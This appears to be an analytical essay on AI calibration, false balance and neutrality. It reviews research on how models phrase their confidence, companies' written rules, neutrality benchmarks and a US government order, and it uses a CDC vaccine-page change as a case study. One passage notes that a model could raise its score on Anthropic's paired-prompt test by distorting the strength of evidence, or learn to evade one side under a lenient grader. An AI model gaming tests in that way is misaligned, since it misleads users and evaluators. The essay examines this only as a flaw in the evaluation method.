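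Someone who had learned what each of GPT-5's phrases for confidence meant on one set of questions would misjudge its confidence by an average of 11 percentage points on similar questions, and by 26 on a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 8 and 12 points, but its phrases differed so little in confidence that readers would learn little from its choice of words. For several models, the clearest signal of confidence was whether they hedged at all.

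Models that reason at length before answering have the same problem. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored how decisive each step of a model's reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared it with estimates of the model's internal confidence. One small DeepSeek model got 63% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems right and 6% of a set of very hard expert questions, but its decisiveness fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. Asking models to express their confidence more faithfully made little difference. The three methods of estimating internal confidence often disagreed, so the size of the gap between expressed and internal confidence is uncertain.

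Researchers are working on remedies. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training a model on answers whose hedges match its own uncertainty. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes rewriting a finished answer so that its wording fits a separate estimate of confidence, which worked better than instructions alone. The best estimates required asking the model the same question many times, which takes a lot of computation.

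For now, a developer would do better to state a percentage from a tested forecasting method than to rely on the model's own phrasing. Matching a model's words to its internal confidence doesn't make that confidence accurate. A model that learned the droplet doctrine from thousands of medical texts would give the same answer every time, and the matching method would count that consistency as confidence.

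### Disputes that never resolve

Forecasting tournament organisers choose questions that will have a clear answer within months. Researchers may never establish how COVID-19 began, in which case nobody could check a system's estimate that the origin was 60% likely to be natural. A developer has to assume that calibration on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them.

There is some reason to think the bots' accuracy will carry over to political disputes over facts. The Metaculus questions included politics, elections and geopolitics, so the bots' skill isn't limited to questions like how many cars there will be. But those questions mostly concern what will happen, whereas political disputes over facts often concern causes, such as whether immigration lowers wages. When a dispute stays unresolved, the evidence is also usually thinner than in other disputes, and people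 with a stake in the answer have written much of what a model learns from.

An AI can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident on political disputes. Suppose it states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 verdicts. It gets 92% right on 900 everyday questions but only 60% right on 100 political disputes. Overall, 88.8% are right, close to the stated 90%. An evaluator who could score only the everyday questions would conclude that the AI was slightly too cautious.

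Developers could test the assumption better than they do. They could ask an AI to forecast evidence that will arrive, such as the result of a planned study on wages, and score those forecasts separately by political subject. They could also change only which party a claim benefits and check whether the AI's stated confidence changes. Neither test shows who is right about the original dispute, but an AI that failed them should not state 90% confidence on it. Until an AI has passed such tests, its stated confidence on unresolved political questions should stay closer to 50% than its record on other questions would suggest.

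### How a deployed model gets new information

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cut-off. Later events don't change what it learned. A developer can give it newer information mainly by connecting it to web search or releasing a new version.

Search makes chatbots much more accurate. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots with search scored 89% to 97% on the American and Canadian questions in their test, while the same chatbots without it scored 51% to 61%, partly through informed guessing. But a chatbot with search may still answer from memory when a question looks like a textbook one. It can also find the right evidence and overrule it, which accounted for about 8% of all the mistakes in the test and 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

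New versions of a model don't reach everyone at once. Businesses that build products on one model may keep using it long after its developer releases a better one, because switching means testing those products again. Two people can therefore get different verdicts on the same day from products that rely on the same company's models.

### Multiplying very large numbers

A mathematical example shows how a verdict goes out of date in a case where it is easy to tell who was right. Schoolchildren multiply two *n*-digit numbers by multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about *n*² steps. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explains the faster method computers usually use in *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026). It applies a Fourier transform to the digits of each number, multiplies the two results point by point, and then reverses the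 transform. The transform works in about log *n* layers, so the total is close to *n* log *n* steps. For numbers with a million digits, *n*² is a trillion and *n* log *n* is about 20 million.

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that no method could do better than *n* log *n*. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that achieved it in 2019. Most specialists thought no faster method was possible, as Harvey acknowledged in a note of October 2026, but nobody had proved it.

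They were wrong. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, including a multiplication method that takes very slightly fewer steps. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, and Buterin notes that the multiplication method would help only with numbers far larger than anyone needs.

Suppose that a model with a training cut-off in early 2026 is still in use, without search, and somebody asks it how fast multiplication can be. It might give a flat verdict:

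> The fastest possible method takes about *n* log *n* steps.

A calibrated answer would be longer:

> The fastest method known in early 2026 takes about *n* log *n* steps. Most specialists think nothing faster exists, but nobody has proved it. I am about 90% confident they are right. A published method with fewer steps would prove them wrong, so it's worth checking for recent work.

And a neutral one might run:

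> Some researchers believe that *n* log *n* steps is the limit, while others regard the question as open.

The flat verdict is now false, and it was never justified, because it presented a conjecture as a theorem. The calibrated answer favours the wrong side, but it includes the date of its information and what to look for, and a short search would turn up the new method. The neutral answer, an even split, has the least error, with a squared-error penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.81 for the calibrated answer and 1 for the flat verdict.

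One case chosen because the experts were wrong can't settle which policy is better, so it helps to add others. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers, is 2. OpenAI has now proved that it is 9/4. AI also helped prove two claims that most mathematicians expected to be true, the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. An AI that had assigned 90% probability to the expected answer on all four questions would have an average penalty of 0.41. At 70% the penalty would be 0.29, still slightly worse than an even split.

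Four famous problems are far too few to show how often mathematicians' conjectures are right, especially since surprising results attract more attention. But they do show why anyone stating a confidence has to account for how past judgments on similar questions turned out. After October 2026, a developer had good reason to lower its AI's confidence in other unproved claims about the fastest possible methods. It could learn this from verdicts that turned out wrong, but neutral answers would have left it no record to learn from.

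Updating an AI faster shortens the time it lags behind the experts, but doesn't help while the experts themselves are wrong. A new model trained in November would have told users about the faster method, but the mistaken belief had by then lasted 55 years, during which no developer could have corrected its AI by consulting specialists. According to vitalik.eth, the October method was no longer the best possible by early December, so even an AI updated in October would have needed another correction.

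### Corrections that nobody announces

Developers do change wrong answers when somebody complains publicly. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries its search engine's AI summaries had answered wrongly, the search engine stopped producing summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses, and DuckDuckGo said it asks users to flag answers and fixes them continuously. Microsoft in effect withheld its verdicts instead of correcting them, which does nothing for people who already believe the false story.

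The public knows about these changes because NPR reported them. No major AI developer appears to publish a regular list of the factual verdicts it has corrected, with the old answer, the new one and the reason. Some publish their AI's default instructions, but of the five leading systems that Suzgun and colleagues tested, only Grok and Claude had instructions that the developer had published in a form the researchers could quote. Those instructions may show that a developer has told its AI to handle a subject differently, but most verdicts come from training and search, which the instructions don't record.

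Newspapers print corrections, and an AI developer could do something similar without publishing anyone's conversations. It could put the same several hundred disputed factual questions to every new version of its AI, publish the dated answers, and note any changed verdicts. Outsiders could then measure how long mistakes lasted, which they now mostly have to guess. A developer that stores conversations could also notify people who had received a wrong answer about a drug or a vaccine, which newspapers can rarely do. But many users might not want a company searching their old conversations for this purpose.

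## Who decides which questions count as open

Any rule that treats open questions differently from settled ones requires someone to judge which are which, and that judgment may be wrong. AI companies now make most of these judgments. They write documents describing how their models should behave, then design tests to check whether the models do. The US government has also begun to set terms for the models it buys.

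### The companies' written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives different instructions for different kinds of question. On factual questions, a model should use reliable sources and emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". On most moral questions, it should describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. Where a topic has several perspectives, it should describe the significant ones fairly and give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Where no valid opposing perspective exists, it should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality".

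OpenAI also regards refusing to discuss a polarising topic as an agenda in itself, because silence favours whatever view already prevails. It counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as "lying by omission". A balanced answer about vaccines that knowingly left out the large studies would seem to break that rule. OpenAI allows a model to explain that a theory has no factual support, but says it should not try to persuade the user. This restriction probably has little effect on whether users change their minds, since in Costello's experiments an AI told only to inform people changed their minds about as much as one told to persuade them.

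The difficulty is that OpenAI leaves words such as "valid" and "significant" to judgment, and its worked examples don't help much with hard cases. OpenAI wants a plain answer on whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and a balanced one on whether to adopt a dog or buy from a breeder. None of the examples attached to the rule is a factual question that divides the public. Balance is reasonable on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, but OpenAI's approved answer also balances the factual claims. It mentions that higher taxes could raise significant revenue and could discourage investment or drive capital abroad, but not how large economists have found these effects to be.

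*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, Claude. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, and to stay accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics. Anthropic also condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague or noncommittal answers that avoid controversy or placate people.

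Askell and colleagues also worry that, because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This is close to the neutralist's premise about correlated error, but they don't draw the neutralist's conclusion. They say Claude may share its views and call claims false, as long as it favours ways of answering that help people weigh evidence for themselves. They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best reply to all of them. For a question about vaccines, those people would include worried parents who are badly misinformed and others who already know the answer and want a source.

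The phrase "lack of empirical consensus" doesn't specify whose consensus counts. If it means the public's, whether vaccines are linked to autism will probably remain an open question for decades. If it means only specialists', an AI in March 2020 would have found something close to consensus among infection-control experts that COVID-19 was not airborne. Askell and colleagues want Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", which would have allowed it to side with the aerosol scientists if it had recognised that their reasons were good.

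In practice, the model often decides which questions count as open. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits the company has used in training since early 2024. One is to avoid siding firmly with any party on an issue the model believes is complex and open to reasonable disagreement. The model learned such beliefs in training, so any mistake it absorbed about the evidence can also affect which questions it treats as open. Hand's test has the same weakness because teachers must judge whether opposing views are contrary to reason, but a model's misjudgment can affect far more people than a teacher's.

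Business customers can also change how a model treats disputed questions. OpenAI lets a company that builds on its models tell them to argue against affirmative action, and accepts that the company's users may not know about the instruction. Anthropic lets such companies turn off balanced answers, for instance in a debate-practice app, but they may not have Claude give false information that could deceive users or endanger their health. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that only an explicit instruction can override objectivity, and promises never to use its own hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT.

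Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the *Model Spec*, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The company also collects public feedback. It argues that publishing the rules helps outsiders tell whether a model's behaviour is deliberate or a fault. Publication does help with the rules themselves, but much less with how they apply to particular questions. A reader can learn that OpenAI rejects false neutrality, but not which disputed factual questions it thinks have a valid opposing view.

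### When acceptance and evidence diverge

OpenAI's rule on attention combines two measures, public acceptance and strength of evidence, which usually agree but sometimes differ widely. If 40% of the public accept a claim that, on the evidence, has a 2% chance of being true, how much of a 300-word answer should the claim get?

One way to combine the measures is to average them. The claim then gets 21% of the answer, or 63 words. Another is to multiply them for each side and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

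(0.40 × 0.02) / (0.40 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.98) ≈ 1.3%

The claim now gets about four words. OpenAI doesn't prescribe either method, and a model could follow its rule faithfully and end up anywhere between the two. The rule also leaves open whether "acceptance" means acceptance by the public or by experts.

Neither result is very satisfactory. An answer that uses 63 words to make the best case for the claim may leave readers thinking it is a serious contender, while four words are too few to explain to the 40% why they are mistaken. The amount of attention a claim gets is a poor measure of false balance. An answer could reasonably devote half its length to a popular mistake if it used that space to describe the evidence against the mistake. Schmid and Betsch's experiments suggest that such rebuttals work. A better rule would let public acceptance influence how much an answer explains, but let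 only the evidence determine how much support it attributes to each side.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

To measure neutrality, Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same political topic from opposite sides, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for Republican healthcare policy. Another AI then compares the replies. It marks the pair as even-handed if both are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether the replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

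Anthropic tested six models in November 2025 on 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard instructions, which tell them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without such instructions. Anthropic also wrote the test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

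The choice of grader changed few judgments of even-handedness. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of them, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. But some of the disagreements bear directly on neutral answers. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one said only that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. Claude failed such pairs because that reply hadn't done what the user asked. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. If a developer trained a model with a grader as lenient as GPT-5, the model could learn to argue properly for one side and politely evade requests to argue for the other.

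On questions of fact, the test could also penalise an honest model. Suppose one prompt asks what research supports a link between vaccines and autism, and its partner asks what research contradicts one. An honest model can't offer evidence of similar strength for both, so a strict marker would rate the pair as uneven. The model could improve its score by making the weak evidence sound stronger or the strong evidence sound weaker. Most of Anthropic's topics are matters of policy, where this problem is milder, but some of its prompts ask the model to evaluate evidence or find research that supports a position.

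The score for acknowledging opposing views has a similar flaw. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of its replies and Llama 4 in 31%, but whether a higher figure is better depends on the claim. Mentioning the opposing view improves an argument for gun control but not a statement that the Earth is round. Anthropic treats even-handedness as the main measure, and acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

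### Asking people what they think of an answer

Other researchers have let the public judge. In a 2025 study, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked people whether AI answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal to answer can show no slant on such a test and still be useless. An accurate statement of a scientific finding may also strike readers as slanted if most members of one party reject the finding.

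Poole-Dayan and colleagues measure the share of publicly acceptable perspectives that an answer includes, so each one it adds raises its score. On the origin of COVID-19, an AI could raise its score by including the frozen-food hypothesis if enough people considered it an acceptable view.

Stray's "maximum equal approval" is more demanding than either, because a refusal is unlikely to please anyone. It works in two steps:

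1. Discard any answer if another one would please one side more without pleasing the other side less.
2. Of the answers that remain, choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

Stray and colleagues applied this to eight kinds of answer on each of their 20 issues. An answer with a paragraph for each side won on 60% of the issues, and the next best kind won on 15%. The default answers of four of the five AI models pleased liberals more than conservatives. The gap was widest for GPT, which averaged 0.72 among liberals and 0.60 among conservatives on a scale from 0 to 1. The issues were questions of value, so the gap doesn't show that GPT had any facts wrong.

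Suppose the method is applied to the question of whether vaccines are linked to autism. Suppose also that a plain account of the evidence gets approval of 0.30 from people who believe in a link and 0.85 from people who don't, while a balanced answer gets 0.60 and 0.62. Both answers pass the first step because each gets higher approval than the other from one side. The balanced answer then wins because its approval gap between the sides is 0.02, compared with 0.55 for the plain account. It would also win if believers were only 5% of the population, because the method compares average approval on each side, regardless of each side's size.

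Stray and colleagues expect a better outcome than this, though they accept that their expectation needs testing. They suspect that most disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust. They also hope that people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push the winning answer towards the truth. That hope is plausible where each side can recognise a bad argument. But so few people in Britain knew which way the MMR evidence pointed that most would have had no reason to object to a balanced answer.

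Participants also explained in their own words what they liked and disliked. Some complained of false balance, more often about balanced answers than about the models' default ones. But such complaints seem to have been rare. The researchers counted complaints only when a participant rated an answer very low, which happened with about 4% of balanced answers, 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones. Only some of the complaints about balanced answers were about false balance, so those must have made up less than 4% of all ratings of balanced answers.

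Some complaints also didn't identify false balance in the strict sense. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Whether governments should fund vouchers is largely a question of value, so this participant was objecting to the other side being included, not to evidence being misreported. Conservatives' approval of answers on abortion was 26% lower when the answers were balanced than when they took the conservative side, and the researchers attribute such large drops to the same objection. A developer therefore can't find false balance by counting complaints, especially since the people whom balance misleads on a factual question are the least likely to notice.

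### Penalising answers that avoid the question

A model can look balanced by saying very little. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method designed to prevent this. It scores a model's answers about matched subjects from left and right, such as socialism and capitalism, on two measures. Sentiment consistency is high if the model uses similar rhetoric about both, and helpfulness consistency is high if its answers are direct and substantive. A model that hedges everything, or presents both sides without resolving anything, scores well on the first but badly on the second.

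During training, prompts meant to improve the balance of the model's rhetoric earn a reward of the form

reward = balance × helpfulness

Multiplying the two scores means good balance can't make up for an empty answer. If they were added, a model could get a decent reward for noncommittal answers. Phan and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts to train Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and compared it with much larger commercial models.

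| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |

The trained model did better than every commercial model on both measures, though unlike them it had trained for this kind of test. Its score also rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's paired prompts, which differ considerably from its training material. Phan and colleagues also gave Claude models Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness. The instructions made the models' rhetoric more consistent but reduced their helpfulness by about as much, which suggests that simply telling a model to be neutral may make its answers emptier.

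This method penalises withholding a conclusion, but it doesn't necessarily reward a correct one. Many of the prompts are requests to argue for or against something, and a helpful reply makes the requested argument. The balance score also depends on two sample answers, one written to lean left and one to lean right, and the highest reward goes to an answer midway between them. If one sample is right about a fact and the other is wrong, the midpoint is partly wrong. Phan and colleagues say that their method leaves consensus positions alone, and they accept that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus. Someone would still have to remove the settled questions before training started.

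They also cite research by Fulay and others, who found that training a model to be truthful made it lean further left on tests of political bias. The material used to teach truthfulness may have been biased, or the tests may score some accurate statements as left-wing. A developer that adjusted its model until the lean disappeared, without finding out which explanation was correct, might make the model less truthful.

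### Letting experts set the standard

Forum AI's *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) relies on professional judgment instead. The researchers interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders about how they judge political information, then turned the interviews into written guidelines. Subject specialists applied the guidelines independently to real answers, and senior experts settled disagreements. AI judges then learned to reproduce the results. The standards for neutrality vary with the kind of prompt, which makes sense because someone asking for a persuasive essay wants something different from someone asking what is true.

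NewsBench handles hindsight better than most critics of false balance do. Its fact-checkers know the date of each answer and judge it by the information available then, so an AI that called COVID-19's transmission uncertain in March 2020 would not lose marks because of what scientists learned later.

The fact-checking could still miss false balance. Wilde and colleagues divide an answer into separate claims and check each one. A checker marks a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and marks it true if the matter is ambiguous or people legitimately disagree. "Many parents, and some doctors, believe there is a link" would pass, because they do believe it. A falsely balanced answer about vaccines could therefore get full marks for factuality. The fault is in the overall impression, so NewsBench would have to detect it through its separate judgment of neutrality.

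Wilde and colleagues recruit panels of experts with varied professional and intellectual backgrounds, because people would lose confidence in a panel that seemed to represent one camp. The specialists also had to agree with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they reached 0.83 when classifying the type of source and 0.69 when deciding whether a state controlled it. This agreement shows that the guidelines are clear, but specialists could also agree while applying guidelines that are wrong.

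### What the US government asks for

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

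Like xAI's two aims for Grok, these principles can seem to conflict when one political camp is wrong about a fact. The order forbids ideological manipulation, but it still allows a model to say which side is right. It doesn't require a balanced answer about vaccines, and the duty to be truthful counts against giving one. The order's weakness is that a government with political views of its own decides what counts as dogma, and the neutrality principle's only example of dogma comes from the side of that government's opponents.

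In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies buy and manage technology, issued guidance telling agencies to put both principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Vendors have to supply at least an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model works and what its limits are, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. None of the minimum requirements would show how often a model's verdicts are right.

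Since that deadline, companies that sell models to the government have had a financial reason to care what officials consider neutral. Under the order, an agency that ends a contract because a vendor broke the principles can charge the vendor for removing the system. The rules cover only what agencies buy, but companies sell much the same models to everyone else. In May 2026 Stray and colleagues wrote that AI companies had reacted to the order by tuning their models against various neutrality tests. If those tests reward false balance, it could spread to the answers the public gets.

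### The CDC's change of wording

The government also publishes facts that AI systems rely on. On 19 November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The agency now called its earlier statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" because, it said, studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading, with an asterisk and a note explaining that it had done so under an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime vaccine critic, told the New York Times that he had ordered the change himself.

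No vaccine could meet a standard that requires ruling out any possible harm. In the large Danish study of the MMR vaccine, the rate of autism among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02, so the study didn't rule out an increase of 2%. About 1% of the children had an autism diagnosis, so an increase of that size would mean one extra case for every 5,000 children vaccinated. A larger study would narrow the interval, but no study can exclude an effect of every possible size, so the standard should be how large an effect the evidence still allows.

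The CDC had a better point about some other infant vaccines. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In July 2025 Andersson, Hviid and colleagues published a study of about 1.2 million Danish children, which found no increase in autism among those who had received more aluminium from their early vaccines. So there was still a gap in the evidence when the CDC changed its page, but it was smaller than in 2012.

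Three simple rules would have an AI respond to this change in very different ways. Under a rule of deferring to official sources, an American AI would probably have followed the CDC. On 18 November it would have told parents that vaccines do not cause autism. A few days later it might have written:

> According to the CDC, the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not evidence-based, because studies have not ruled out a link.

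Parents would have received a different answer even though no major study had changed the evidence. Similarly, an AI that copied the CIA would have changed its answer on COVID-19's origin in January 2025. The developer could instead defer to most of the world's health authorities. WHO's vaccine safety committee reaffirmed in December 2025 that the evidence shows no causal link, so the AI's answer would have stayed the same under this version of the rule. Deferring to authorities lets the developer avoid judging the science, and anyone can check whether the AI has reported their positions correctly. But somebody still has to choose the authorities, and many of them were wrong at the same time in March 2020.

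A rule that counts public disagreement would have produced a balanced answer both before and after the change. The amount of disagreement required would depend on how many sides an answer can include. Stray and colleagues suggest that if an answer can include *k* sides, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population should have its view represented. If 20% of people believed in a link, their view would be guaranteed a place in an answer with five sides but not in one with two. Under this rule, it doesn't matter whether the view is plausible. The CDC's new page could also persuade more people that a link is likely, which would strengthen the case for including their view. A health secretary could then influence an AI's answer by changing public opinion, just as a solvent manufacturer could by buying advertisements.

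A rule that weighs evidence would have changed the answer very little:

> Vaccines almost certainly do not cause autism. Confidence is about 99% for the MMR vaccine and about 95% for other infant vaccines, which fewer studies cover. In November 2025 the CDC changed its page to tell readers that studies have not ruled out a link, though no new large study had found one. This answer should change if large studies do find a link.

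The percentages are illustrative. The answer reports what the CDC did because a parent who has seen the news will want it explained, but it doesn't treat the change as a new finding.

| Rule | Before the CDC's change | After it | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to the CDC | No link | A link is not ruled out | A decision by US officials |
| Defer to most health authorities | No link | No link | Many authorities changing position |
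| Count public disagreement | Both views | Both views, perhaps with more space for a link | A shift in public opinion |
| Weigh the evidence | Almost certainly no link | The same, with a note on the CDC's change | New studies |

The companies' own rules mostly favour weighing evidence, but less firmly than they did before November 2025. OpenAI asks for reliable sources and for the position with the strongest scientific support. For years a model could meet both requirements on vaccines by quoting the CDC, but a model that still treats the CDC as a reliable source on this question now has to choose between them. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to disagree with experts for good reason, but an AI might also take a dispute between national health agencies as a lack of consensus and so give a balanced answer.

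If an AI developer decides which questions are open by weighing the evidence itself, a private company can overrule a public health agency. Many people would find that alarming even if the company was right about vaccines, and a company with federal contracts might not dare to do it. This approach would have allowed an AI to contradict WHO on airborne spread in March 2020, but only if its developer had judged the evidence better than WHO's advisers did, which is a lot to expect.

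A developer can reduce this risk by looking at why an official body changed its position. WHO moved towards accepting airborne spread after researchers had documented outbreaks and published their evidence, whereas the CDC changed its page on autism by applying a different standard to much the same studies. An AI should give much more weight to a change based on new evidence than to a change in the standard applied. A reader can tell which kind it is by checking what new evidence the agency cited.
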